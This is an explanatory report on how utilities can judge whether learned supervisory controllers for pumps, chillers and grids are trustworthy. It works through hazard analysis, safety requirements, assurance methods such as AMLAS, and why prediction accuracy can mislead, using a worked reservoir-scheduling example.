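# What evidence justifies trusting learned supervisory controllers in critical infrastructure

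## What a learned supervisory controller does and what trusting it means

A learned supervisory controller is software that uses a model trained on data to help set targets for the equipment in a plant or network. It may decide how many chillers run in a data centre, how much chemical a waterworks adds to raw water, or when a town's pumps fill its reservoir. Simpler controllers below it move the valves and drive the motors. Older supervisory software follows rules and equations that one person wrote and another can check, whereas at least part of a learned controller's behaviour comes from past data rather than from anything a person wrote.

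This matters most in critical infrastructure, services such as electricity and drinking water whose loss quickly does harm. A utility that gives such a controller authority over its pumps or generators needs reasons to think this is acceptable. Accurate predictions and a lower energy bill, the obvious reasons, cover only part of what people mean by trusting the controller.

### The layers of control

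Engineers often describe industrial control with the Purdue model, which arranges systems in levels from the equipment up to the office network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, numbers the levels from 0 to 5. Level 0 consists of sensors, which measure, and actuators, which move things such as valves, motors and circuit breakers. Level 1 consists of local controllers, typically small industrial computers. Each keeps some quantity near a target value, called its setpoint, by continually measuring and correcting it. Levels 2 and 3 are supervisory. Level 2 covers a single process and includes the operators' screens. Level 3 covers a whole site and includes the archives of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are business networks,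 which are outside the control system itself.

The same layers recur across infrastructure, though a grid that spans a region fits a ladder drawn for factories only loosely.

| Layer | Power | Water | Cooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 0: sensors and actuators | Current sensors, circuit breakers | Level sensors, pumps | Temperature sensors, valves, compressors |
| Level 1: local controllers | Governor holding a turbine at its ordered output | Controller starting and stopping one pump | A chiller's own controller, holding its water temperature |
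| Levels 2–3: supervisory control | Dispatch software ordering an output from each generator | Scheduler deciding which pumps run and when | Plant software deciding how many chillers run |
| Protection system (separate) | Relay that opens a breaker on a fault | Float switch that cuts pump power at a high level | Cut-out that stops a chiller before its water freezes |

Supervisory decisions usually come minutes apart. In a plant that chills water to cool a building, they include how many chillers to run, which ones and in what order, what pressure the pumps should hold, and how to adjust the chilled-water target, according to the manufacturer Trane (2026). A grid operator does the same kind of job on a much larger scale. ERCOT, which manages most of the Texas grid, balances about 1,250 generating units against demand in real time (ERCOT, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025).

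A learned supervisory controller belongs at level 2 or 3. CISA's examples of AI at those levels flag equipment anomalies, predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators, but none of them sends a setpoint.

The protection system is equipment separate from the control hierarchy. It trips or shuts down the plant when a dangerous limit is reached, and it should work whatever the control layers are doing. Even good protection does not make every supervisory mistake tolerable, because a shutdown is often itself a loss of service. For example, a cut-out that stops every chiller protects the chillers but lets the servers overheat. Protection against one hazard can also leave another uncovered, as when a float switch prevents a reservoir from overflowing but not from running dry.

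### One cycle of a predictive controller

The following example, which later sections also use, is invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A town draws its water from a reservoir with a surface area of 500 square metres. Two pumps fill it, each delivering 200 cubic metres an hour, and the town's peak demand is 300 cubic metres an hour. A learned scheduler commands the pumps every 15 minutes.

With *n* pumps running and a demand of *D* cubic metres an hour, the water level changes over one 15-minute interval by

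Δh = 0.25 × (200*n* − *D*) / 500 metres.

At peak demand, the level therefore falls 15 centimetres per interval with no pump running, falls 5 with one, and rises 5 with both.

The scheduler first reads the level, which pumps are running, the time of day and the price of electricity. Suppose the level is 12 centimetres above the lowest permitted, and the learned model forecasts peak demand for the whole of the next hour. The scheduler then predicts the result of each of the 3⁴ = 81 plans for running none, one or two pumps in each of four 15-minute intervals. It discards the 59 plans whose predicted level breaks the limit at the end of any interval, and looks for the cheapest of the remaining 22. Eight of these need only five pump-intervals (one pump running for 15 minutes counts as one), and a changing tariff or a penalty on motor starts would break the tie. The scheduler sends the pump commands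 for the first interval only, then reads the level again 15 minutes later and repeats the calculation. Engineers call this model predictive control.

All eight of the cheapest plans finish the hour 2 centimetres above the limit. This is expected, because the calculation assigns no value to water left in the reservoir at the end of the hour, so the optimiser uses it. Designers deal with this by having the optimiser plan further ahead or by requiring a minimum final level. The new reading every 15 minutes also helps. If demand runs 20 cubic metres an hour above the forecast, the level drops an extra centimetre per interval, and the next plan accounts for that.

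The controller uses the same prediction to discard dangerous plans and to pick the cheapest of those that remain. If the model underestimates demand, a plan that will empty the reservoir can pass the check on limits and also look cheap.

In the reservoir, only the demand forecast is learned, since the rest follows from geometry. A model for data-centre cooling has more to learn. In *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, Smolaks (2025) points to dozens of interacting variables, including compressor operation, flow speeds and even the placement of floor tiles. A model that has learned their combined effect can replace equations that would be very laborious to write.

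### Learned policies, and who carries out the command

Reinforcement learning is another way to build the scheduler. The software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, usually in a simulator. ERCOT explains that some of these methods directly learn a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. A policy for the reservoir would take in the level, the hour and the price and output the number of pumps to run. It need not list candidate plans or forecast the level. The designer would typically penalize the policy during training for letting the level fall below the permitted minimum, which discourages bad commands but does not rule them out. Unless someone adds a separate check, no step discards such commands when the policy runs.

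When a learned model sits inside an optimiser, an assessor can compare its predictions with what the plant then did, and the limits appear as explicit conditions in the code. The assessor of a policy that issues commands directly can examine only those commands and their consequences. Some designs combine the two, for instance by running a policy's proposals through a predictive check, so it helps to ask which part of a given product is learned and what enforces its limits.

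Learned supervisory controllers also differ in who acts on their output. In advisory mode, a person carries out the controller's recommendations, while in direct control they take effect without approval. The same software can often do either. Smolaks expects data-centre operators to favour advisory mode in the short term, partly because it builds confidence, but notes that it cannot match the efficiency gains of full automation. One likely reason is that a scheduler acting every 15 minutes, like the reservoir's, issues 96 commands a day, and no operator will consider all of them equally carefully.

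Companies do move from advice to direct control. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"* reports a Korean company's announcement that AI which had only suggested settings would now choose and execute them without operator intervention. Google did the same with its data-centre cooling in 2018. Even if the model stays the same, this step changes what the evidence has to support, because a person no longer screens out bad recommendations before they take effect in the plant.

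### What trust has to cover

A utility that says it trusts its pump scheduler may mean that the scheduler brings a benefit, that it does no harm, or that the town still gets water when the scheduler fails. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

The scheduler's benefit is how much less the town pays for pumping compared with its previous control, given the same weather and demand. A year of lower bills is decent evidence of a benefit, provided someone has worked out what the bills would otherwise have been. It is weak evidence about whether the reservoir will run dry on an unusual day.

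Harm here means problems the controller causes while working exactly as built. It might overfill or drain the reservoir, or wear out the pumps by constantly starting and stopping them. An optimiser can increase the risk of harm by achieving part of its saving from a margin that a cautious operator would have kept, as the 2 centimetres left in the worked example show. A manager who looks only at the savings will find them reassuring, even though they may mean that the plant is running closer to its limits.

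Continuity concerns the hours after the controller stops, perhaps because a server crashes, a sensor link drops, or an operator no longer trusts it and switches it off. If the pumps hold their last command at peak demand with one pump running, the water level falls 20 centimetres an hour, and a one-metre reserve lasts five hours. With no pumps running, the level falls 60 centimetres an hour, and the same reserve lasts 100 minutes. With both pumps running and almost no demand at night, the level rises nearly 80 centimetres an hour. Because holding the last command can leave the level too low or too high, the town needs a fallback controller, a simpler and already trusted form of control that takes over.

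How hard it is to provide a safe fallback depends on the plant. Vigilent, a US company that sells machine-learning control for cooling, told Smolaks that its fail-safes provide full cooling if the AI controls have a problem. This wastes energy but keeps servers cold. By contrast, running both pumps would eventually flood the reservoir, and a power grid has no equivalent setting because generation has to follow demand from moment to moment. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that customers could lose electricity or running water when a utility's AI-based control fails. Whether they do depends largely on the fallback, the protection system and the staff on shift, and very little on the learned model's accuracy.

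### Where such controllers run in 2026

Forecasting is the established use of machine learning in grid control rooms. In *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*, Cremer, Kelly and colleagues (2024) report a survey of about 110 specialists, 48% of whom said machine learning was already in use for forecasting demand and distributed generation. No other control-room use, from risk assessment to emergencies, got above 9%. These figures are old by now, since the survey took place in late 2022 and early 2023, according to *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a brochure from CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers.

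More recent accounts of the power sector show a similar order of uses. In August 2025 ERCOT was using learned tools to forecast battery charge and large flexible loads, and was developing a detector for anomalies in market prices. It listed faster real-time optimisation of power flows only as a possibility. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found utilities using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance work. Uneven output and poor audit trails held back wider use. One expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Verdantix, in its *Market Insight*, likewise considers real-time autonomous control of grids limited.

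Direct control is further along in cooling, where Vigilent has applied machine learning since 2008 and several competitors now sell products that set equipment parameters automatically. Customers remain wary. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), 71% of data-centre respondents would let a suitably trained AI analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms, but only 31% would let it adjust settings such as cooling setpoints within preset ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. Only 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment automatically. These percentages measure willingness, so actual use could be much lower.

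The clearest case in water is the Hwaseong treatment plant in South Korea. In its own account, *AI Water Treatment Plant*, the state water company K-water says the plant operates autonomously and that its successful pilot ended in April 2022. Visitors from the American Water Works Association also describe AI running the major treatment processes, down to the inlet valves. According to a summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, the plant can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day and still has 25 employees, but people have little part in setting the chemical doses.

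The model's spread is harder to establish. That summary gives a plan to equip 43 K-water plants by 2024, but Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, still describes the savings from expanding to 43 plants as projected. Korea's local waterworks are only beginning to adopt it. Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026) announced in April what the city calls the country's first such project for a local system.

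Neither the grid survey nor the data-centre survey counts the plants under direct control, so how common they are remains unknown from these sources. Regulators may not have the figure either. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that New York's regulators opened an audit on 17 September 2026 of how the state's gas, water and electric utilities use AI.

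## Turning hazards into requirements that can be tested

Suppose the vendor of the reservoir's scheduler reports that its demand forecasts are off by 4% on average. The town can conclude very little from this figure until someone works out how large an error the reservoir can absorb. If an engineer finds that a plan can tolerate 40 cubic metres an hour of unexpected demand, the vendor's data can be checked against that limit. The engineer may also find that the average hardly matters, because the reservoir runs low on the few afternoons when the forecast is least accurate.

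Picardi, Paterson and colleagues made this point about machine learning in general in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (2020). They want developers to argue that a model satisfies specific safety requirements, which come from its role in a larger system, and they accept test results as evidence only if the results bear on those requirements. In one of their examples, a model must identify medical conditions in scans from UK hospitals. The data must therefore include scans from all four models of MRI machine in use there, and the evidence is that the training set does. Requirement mapping does the same for a whole plant. Engineers trace each hazard to requirements, each requirement to a component, and each component's duty to evidence.

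### Finding the hazards

Process industries usually look for hazards with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The chemical company ICI pioneered the method, according to *The Role of HAZOPS in Getting It Right First Time* (Lihou, 1990). Lihou had by then led such studies for clients in the water industry. The International Electrotechnical Commission's guide to the method is IEC 61882 (IEC, 2016). As the consultancy Primatech describes it, a team divides the plant into sections called nodes, such as a pipe or a vessel, and states what each should do. It then applies guide words such as No, More and Less to quantities such as flow and pressure. For each deviation, the team brainstorms the causes, the consequences and the safeguards already in place.

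For the pipe that fills the reservoir, "No flow" at peak demand could mean that both pumps have tripped, someone has closed a valve, or the scheduler predicted low demand. "More flow" could mean that both pumps stay on overnight, in which case the float switch is the safeguard. Teams can apply the same words to information. If the level reading is "More" than the true level, the scheduler may leave the pumps off while the reservoir empties. A handbook chapter, *Advanced Aspects of HAZOP Study*, uses the name CHAZOP for a full examination of a plant's computer system.

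STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps. Analysts begin by naming the losses, such as a fire that the town cannot put out, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a level below 1.0 metre. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands the pumps and what information comes back. Next they ask how each command could be unsafe, and there are four ways. For a command to run both pumps, these are:

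- nobody gives the command, although demand is at its peak and the level is close to 1.0 metre;
- the scheduler gives it when the reservoir is already nearly full;
- it comes too late, after the level has already fallen below 1.0 metre;
- the pumps stop too soon or run on for too long.

Finally, the analysts look for what could cause each of these. A level sensor may stick, the training data may not include a heatwave, or a correct command may get lost on the radio link to the pumps. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail.

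The STPA Handbook also reports that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that HAZOP and other older methods had found, plus many more, often involving software and no broken part. This claim deserves some caution because Leveson, who co-wrote the handbook, developed STPA, and the handbook's source for the comparisons is talks at MIT's own workshops. The claim is plausible for a learned scheduler, though, because a scheduler can send a bad command while every part of it works as designed.

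STPA is harder to apply when a learned policy issues commands directly, because an analyst cannot tell from inspecting a neural network when it will stop a pump. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore look for unsafe actions by experiment. They divide the task into phases, add disturbances such as sensor noise, delays and slow actuators, and record where the policy fails. The results guide further training and give the bounds within which the policy behaved safely. Their test case is a delivery drone that flies through a forest and lands, and they acknowledge that the method gives no formal guarantee. A reservoir policy's task could also be divided into phases, such as the morning peak and the overnight refill.

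### Writing the requirements and assigning them

Leveson and Thomas derive a safety constraint by inverting a hazard, so "the level falls below 1.0 metre" becomes "the level must never fall below 1.0 metre". A tester would reject this constraint because it doesn't state when it applies. The bottom metre is a reserve for fighting fires, so the level is supposed to drop into it during a fire. No controller can hold the level during a power cut, or at peak demand with one pump out of service. The requirement should therefore apply only when both pumps are available, the power is on and there is no fire. The town needs a different requirement for power cuts, perhaps for a standby generator.

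Engineers then decide which component must meet each requirement. It helps to separate limits on commands from limits on the state of the plant. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials of learned chiller control by DeepMind and Trane that had 59 limits on commands and 24 on the state of the plant. The software could guarantee the limits on commands because it checked each command before sending it, but it could keep temperatures and flows within their limits only if its model predicted them correctly. For the reservoir, a cap on pump starts limits commands, so ordinary code can enforce it by counting starts, whereas meeting the level limits depends on the demand forecast.

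Keeping some duties away from the learned part also makes regulatory requirements easier to meet. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, considers a control system safety related if it significantly reduces the risk of a hazard and, with other measures, brings the overall risk down to a tolerable level. If the town relied on the scheduler to protect the fire reserve, the scheduler would probably meet this definition. Someone would then have to demonstrate its reliability to the standard for safety functions, which is much harder for a neural network than for a float switch.

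The town could use a runtime monitor in the control room that checks the level and every command, and switches the pumps to a fallback controller at the pumping station if something is wrong. The fallback has its own level sensor, starts both pumps when the level is low and stops them when it is high. It also takes over automatically if it loses contact with the control room for up to 10 minutes.

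That takeover time determines the margins. With both pumps off at peak demand, the level falls a centimetre a minute, or 10 centimetres during a ten-minute takeover, so the monitor must hand over by the time the level reaches 1.10 metres. With both pumps on and hardly any demand, the level rises just over 13 centimetres in the same time, so the monitor acts at 3.66 metres. The scheduler plans to stay another 2 centimetres inside these levels to allow for forecast error. The limit on forecast error is therefore 40 cubic metres an hour, which would change the level by 2 centimetres in 15 minutes.

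Together the margins take up a tenth of the 2.8 metres between the limits. They also rule out all eight of the cheapest plans in the earlier example, which finished the hour 2 centimetres above the minimum. Three of those plans ended with both pumps off, so if the link had been lost at that moment, the water level would have fallen into the fire reserve after two minutes.

| Requirement | The scheduler's part | What the town relies on | Evidence |
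| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level never below 1.0 m (fire reserve) | Plans to stay above 1.12 m | Monitor hands over at 1.10 m; fallback starts both pumps | Low-level tests on site, including one with a stuck sensor |
| Level never above 3.8 m (overflow) | Plans to stay below 3.64 m | Monitor hands over at 3.66 m; float switch cuts pump power | Trip tests of the float switch |
| At most 12 starts per pump in 24 hours | Counts the starts in each plan | Monitor blocks a thirteenth start | Test commands that break the cap |
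| Fallback in control within 10 minutes of lost communication | None | Timer in the fallback controller | Timed disconnections, by day and by night |
| Forecast for the next 15 minutes within 40 m³/h of actual demand, 99% of the time, inside the operating domain | The learned model must meet this | The learned model | Forecasts for periods kept out of training, split by season and type of day |
| Fallback in control outside the operating domain | None | Monitor; operator reports fires and burst mains | Tests that break each condition in turn |

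Only the forecast row is a requirement on the learned model. With 96 intervals a day, a 99% success rate allows about one miss a day, or 350 a year. That would be too many if protecting the fire reserve depended on the forecasts. In this design, a bad forecast when the level is low causes a handover to the fallback controller, which is inconvenient for the town but not dangerous.

The float switch appears only in the overflow row, because preventing the reservoir from emptying requires starting pumps. The separation of duties also has to hold in practice. If the monitor and the scheduler both read one level sensor and it sticks at 2 metres, neither will react as the reservoir empties, so the monitor should compare that reading with the station's. The operator is deliberately given no duty in the table with a deadline of minutes, because the person on shift may be dealing with something else.

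The last two rows depend on the operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the scheduler may act. For the reservoir it might include air temperatures between −5 and 32 °C, fresh readings from every sensor, both pumps in service, and no fire or burst main. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, treats such a requirement as a contract:

for every input *i*: if *A*(*i*) holds, then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) holds.

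Here *A* is the set of assumptions about the operating domain, *M*(*i*) is the output of the machine-learning system, and *G* is the requirement on that output, in this case an error of at most 40 cubic metres an hour. The requirement applies only when *A* is true. A model can therefore meet it in full and still be useless at 35 °C, so another component has to detect when the plant has left the domain. A narrow domain makes the forecast requirement easier to meet, but the scheduler is then switched off for more of the year.

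Nobody can test every input, so Burton replaces "every" with a minimum probability that *G* holds given that *A* does. The 99% in the table is one such minimum. Whether a model meets it depends on how often each condition occurs, so a model could reach 99% over a year while failing on every hot Saturday afternoon.

### From requirement to model: AMLAS

The forecast requirement still has to be turned into something a data scientist can build. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for doing this. It has six stages, each of which also produces part of a written safety argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages and illustrates them with software that recognises stop signs from a car's camera.

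Stage 1, scoping, establishes what the component must achieve in its system, whatever technology it uses. The car must detect a stop sign early enough to brake comfortably, so the engineers require correct detection in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. In stage 2 they translate this into requirements on the model, covering both performance and robustness. They require a score of at least 0.90 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obstruction. These ranges define the operating domain as a list of features with limits. The equivalent for the reservoir would be the 40 cubic metres an hour, over stated ranges of temperature, day type and sensor noise. Engineers can check the translation through expert review, or by simulating a system whose model just meets the requirements.

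Stage 3 covers the data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the team has photographs from Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so it removes the signs that British roads do not have. It also finds too few pictures of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. A water company might find that its records predate a new housing estate or contain only one hard freeze. The team prepares separate data for development, internal testing and final verification, and the developers never see the verification data while they work.

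In stage 4, the developers train candidate models, log the reasons for their choices, and run the internal tests. In stage 5, an independent team verifies the chosen model on deliberately difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to learned policies. Its worked example shows why the independent tests matter. A simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 random trials, it met all three requirements, reaching the goal 60.2% of the time, averaging 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and hitting the obstacle 7.6% of the time. The verification team then ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. The vehicle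 failed two of the three requirements in these trials, as its success rate fell to 57.6% and its time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps.

The same example shows how easily evidence can fail to match a requirement. The requirement limits the time in unsafe zones, but the tests report an average over missions, and an average of 15.9 steps is compatible with many missions well above 20. The formulas for a mathematical check also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that this is only a mistake in the write-up, but it is a good reason to have someone compare each formal requirement with the plain-language original.

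In Stage 6, deployment, engineers record their assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs, and test the model again in the system that will use it. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a compressed version of the model, which may be less accurate, so the team repeats the verification. Monitoring must then continue for as long as the model is in use.

Paterson and colleagues list applications of AMLAS including automatic braking for pedestrians, a wildfire alert system, and a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis, but none in power, water or cooling. The sepsis system is probably the closest to a supervisory controller, since it uses reinforcement learning to recommend settings for a process that nobody can fully describe. Its developers had most difficulty with the first two stages of AMLAS, and needed clinicians and safety engineers to help define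 unsafe treatment. A waterworks will probably spend much of its effort on those stages too.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given. If one is missing, a team can complete all six stages perfectly and still have an unsafe plant. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. The sensors on its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected behaviour, but nobody had put it into the software requirements, and the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface.

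The reservoir's table has a similar gap. It doesn't forbid stopping both pumps at once, which can cause a pressure surge that bursts the pipe. Two of the eight cheapest plans in the earlier example did this at the start of the last quarter-hour. The town's operators may have stopped the pumps one at a time for twenty years without writing the practice down.

Luo and colleagues ran into this problem with their chillers. The building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a rule, but they found it very difficult to list all the rules beforehand, especially in mathematical form, because they had never needed to. The project therefore started with everyone's best attempt at a list, which changed during the trials.

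Some of the changes were necessary because requirements conflicted. On some control cycles the chiller software discarded every possible command, and the developers had to find the contradictory constraints and agree on a fix with Trane. The reservoir has the same conflict if a pump has used up its 12 starts while the level is falling towards 1.0 metre. The town should decide in advance that supplying water matters more than limiting pump wear, and write an exception into the cap on starts. Burton expects conflicts when one model serves several safety goals, and thinks many applications will need a narrower operating domain, or lower expectations of availability, before anyone can make a convincing case for them.

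Several remedies make omissions less likely. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for accident scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps in them. This adds work to a method that, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) points out, already takes a lot of expert labour. That paper proposes using language models to help. A language model could suggest the pressure surge in seconds, but someone who knows the pipe would still have to judge whether it matters.

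The old controller is another source of requirements. Luo and colleagues regularly compared their software's decisions with those of the rule-based controller it replaced. Several times the old controller had done something their constraints prohibited, and they relaxed the constraints. The reverse comparison seems at least as useful for safety. If the scheduler proposes something that no operator has done in ten years, such as stopping both pumps together, someone should ask the operators why they have never done it.

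Some hazards will emerge only in use. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer that had gone through AMLAS. In deployment, users encountered cases where the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue. The original analysis had missed this hazard, and the team had to re-evaluate that analysis.

No method can show that a list of hazards is complete, so it is worth relying on equipment that responds to the state of the plant, whatever caused it. A float switch will stop an overflow even if nobody foresaw the cause, but it will not prevent a burst pipe, because nobody had thought of that hazard when they installed it.

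## What prediction accuracy and failure-free hours can show

The average error of the reservoir scheduler's demand forecasts and the number of hours it has run without a failure are both easy to collect. The waterworks already records actual demand, so forecast error takes little work to calculate, and the town can use it to compare two vendors on the same year of data. The town also needs it to check the limit on forecast error in the requirements table, which is 40 cubic metres an hour. When the vendor retrains the model, rerunning it on the same held-out months will quickly show if something has broken, such as a meter that now reports in litres.

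It would also be unfair to ask for much more evidence for a learned controller than the old controller had. A town may have no test report for the timer that runs its pumps. In the chiller trials of Luo and colleagues, the rule-based controller broke the limits on the plant's state about as often as the learned one.

### A model that predicts well and ignores the pump

Low error on past data means less when a model has to predict the effects of its own commands. The town's scheduler mostly avoids this problem because it learns only the demand. But suppose a nearby village has a reservoir of the same size, and its vendor trains a model to predict the water level directly from old records. A timer has always run one pump from midnight to 6 a.m., delivering 200 cubic metres an hour. The villagers draw 20 cubic metres an hour then and 60 for the rest of the day. The level therefore rises 9 centimetres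 every 15 minutes at night and falls 3 by day.

Two rules fit these records perfectly: the pump raises the level, and the level rises between midnight and six. A model that has learned the second rule will have no error on ten years of records, including any year the vendor keeps out of training.

Suppose an optimiser uses this model to schedule the pump, starting at midnight with the level at 1.30 metres, 30 centimetres above the fire reserve. The model predicts a rise of 9 centimetres per 15-minute interval whether or not the pump runs, so the cheapest plan leaves it off, and the level actually falls by 1 centimetre per interval. The scheduler reads the true level every 15 minutes, but the model repeats the same wrong prediction, and by 6 a.m. the level is 1.06 metres. From then on the model predicts a fall of 3 centimetres per interval whether or not the pump runs, so the optimiser still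 leaves it off. By 6:30 a.m. the village is about to draw on its fire reserve.

Running the pump for one afternoon would have exposed the mistake. With the pump on at 3 p.m., the level rises 7 centimetres per interval, but the model predicts a fall of 3 centimetres. Plant records seldom contain such an afternoon, because a controller that works well tends to do the same thing every day. Luo and colleagues found the same fault in a chiller model that had low error even though its predictions did not depend on the commands it was given.

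*Very Exciting* (Raisch, Koch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can matter. The researchers trained neural networks on data from 64 simulated houses, then used them to control the heating in 32 others. Some networks learned from ordinary operation, in which a simple controller held a set temperature. Others learned from houses where the researchers varied the heating, for example by ramping it up and down at random.

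| | Trained on ordinary operation | Trained on varied heating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error on ordinary data | 0.03–0.08 °C | 0.14–0.34 °C |
| Average error while controlling a house | 1.1–3.6 °C | 0.14–0.36 °C |
| Control cost (discomfort plus heating) | 4,597–81,198 | 607–737 |

A buyer who compared the networks' accuracy on ordinary data would have been using the wrong measure. The networks that performed badly did so because the predictive controller took the houses into conditions that the old controller had never produced. The worst network also used the least heating, about half as much as the good ones, so a buyer who looked only at its energy bill would have thought it a success.

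Another remedy is to build some physics into the model. In Raisch, Germann and colleagues (2026), *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control*, a plain neural network predicted the temperatures of eight simulated houses with a typical error of 0.32 °C. The best model built around a simple heat-flow equation had an error of 0.92 °C with the same 12 days of training data. But the network's average control cost was 5,503, compared with 177 for the physical model and 265 for an ordinary feedback controller, which makes no predictions. In the equation, heating raises the temperature, so the physical model cannot ignore the heating. Both studies tested control only on simulated houses, and the difference in control performance could be much smaller or larger in a chiller plant or a water network.

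### Objective mismatch

Researchers call this problem objective mismatch: developers train a model to predict well and then use it to choose actions, but accurate predictions don't guarantee good control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues introduced the term in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They started with a model that could balance a pole on a simulated cart, with a score of 176. They then adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make it control worse without predicting worse. The score fell to 98, while the model's fit to held-out data improved slightly. Because they made this change deliberately, the experiment proves that a model can predict well and control poorly, but not that ordinary training often produces such models.

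By 2023 there were enough proposed remedies for Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, to survey 46 papers. One popular approach trains the model to get the value of each decision right, even if it gets other details wrong. The survey also gives a bound that explains why the old controller's habits matter so much. The gap between the performance that a model predicts for a new control policy and the performance the policy really achieves is at most

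*C* × (√ε<sub>model</sub> + 2√ε<sub>policy</sub>).

Here ε<sub>model</sub> is the model's error on data that the old controller generated, ε<sub>policy</sub> measures how far the new policy's choices depart from the old controller's, and *C* is a constant that grows with the policy's planning horizon. More data and better training can shrink the first term but not the second. In the village, the timer never pumped by day, so ε<sub>policy</sub> is infinite for any policy that does, and the bound guarantees nothing. This limits the bound's use in supporting claims of savings, because a new controller saves money by doing things that the old one did not.

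More recent experiments suggest that accuracy helps up to a point. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) gave extra training to a model that plans how to push a block to a target. One round reduced its prediction error by 32% and raised its success rate from 90% to 94%. Four more rounds reduced the error by a further 11% with no measurable gain in success. Across those later versions, error and success were almost uncorrelated (−0.01), though the tests could not have detected a gain of less than about 4 percentage points. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a smaller comparison of three models, in which the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst at long-range planning.

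Cheung and He learned more by looking at where their data came from than by looking at the average error. Before the extra training, the model succeeded 80% of the time when the block started where training data were scarce, and 100% of the time where they were plentiful. An assessor can ask for the same breakdown of a plant's records. The source of the data also mattered in *Very Exciting*, where prediction error tracked control cost closely when the researchers measured it on data from the predictive controller's own operation. Error measured on such data would be much better evidence than a vendor's usual error figure, but nobody can collect the data from a real plant until the controller has begun to act on the plant.

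### Rare errors, and errors in the costly direction

Even when the model only forecasts demand, its average error doesn't show how often it makes large errors. Suppose two forecasters for the town both have an average error of 8 cubic metres an hour. The first is always off by 8. The second is off by 4 in 95% of intervals and by 84 in the remaining 5%. The first never exceeds the limit of 40, while the second exceeds it in about five intervals a day. When the second underestimates demand by 84, the level drops 4.2 centimetres further than planned in a single interval, more than twice the margin that the scheduler keeps.

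The average can also hide which quantity a model gets wrong. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built models of a small puzzle about fetching a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. Only six of the puzzle's twelve variables affect the right decision. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other. The one whose errors fell mainly on irrelevant variables led to success 97% of the time, and the other only 37%. They also found that models trained on data could be systematically wrong about rare events that decided the outcome, because those events added little to the average. Similarly, a water company's model might predict the pressure in fifty streets very well but the reservoir level badly.

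The direction of an error matters too. *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025), a study of how to schedule power stations, notes that a shortage of electricity costs far more than a surplus. The usual training measure, mean squared error, penalises errors in either direction equally. If a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus of the same size, the cheapest forecast to act on is one that demand will exceed only 10% of the time. That forecast will score worse on accuracy than an unbiased one. Grid operators in California may deliberately adjust demand forecasts so that more generation is available to ramp up, according to *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026).

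A forecaster can instead give a range, which is more useful than a single number because the scheduler can plan for the top of it. The ranges are calibrated if, for example, 90% of outcomes fall inside the 90% ranges. But calibration is also an average. If the town has ten very hot days a year, ranges that contain only 40% of outcomes on those days and 91.4% on the others are still calibrated over the year. The assessor should therefore check calibration separately for heat, holidays and cold snaps, although ten hot days a year provide little data.

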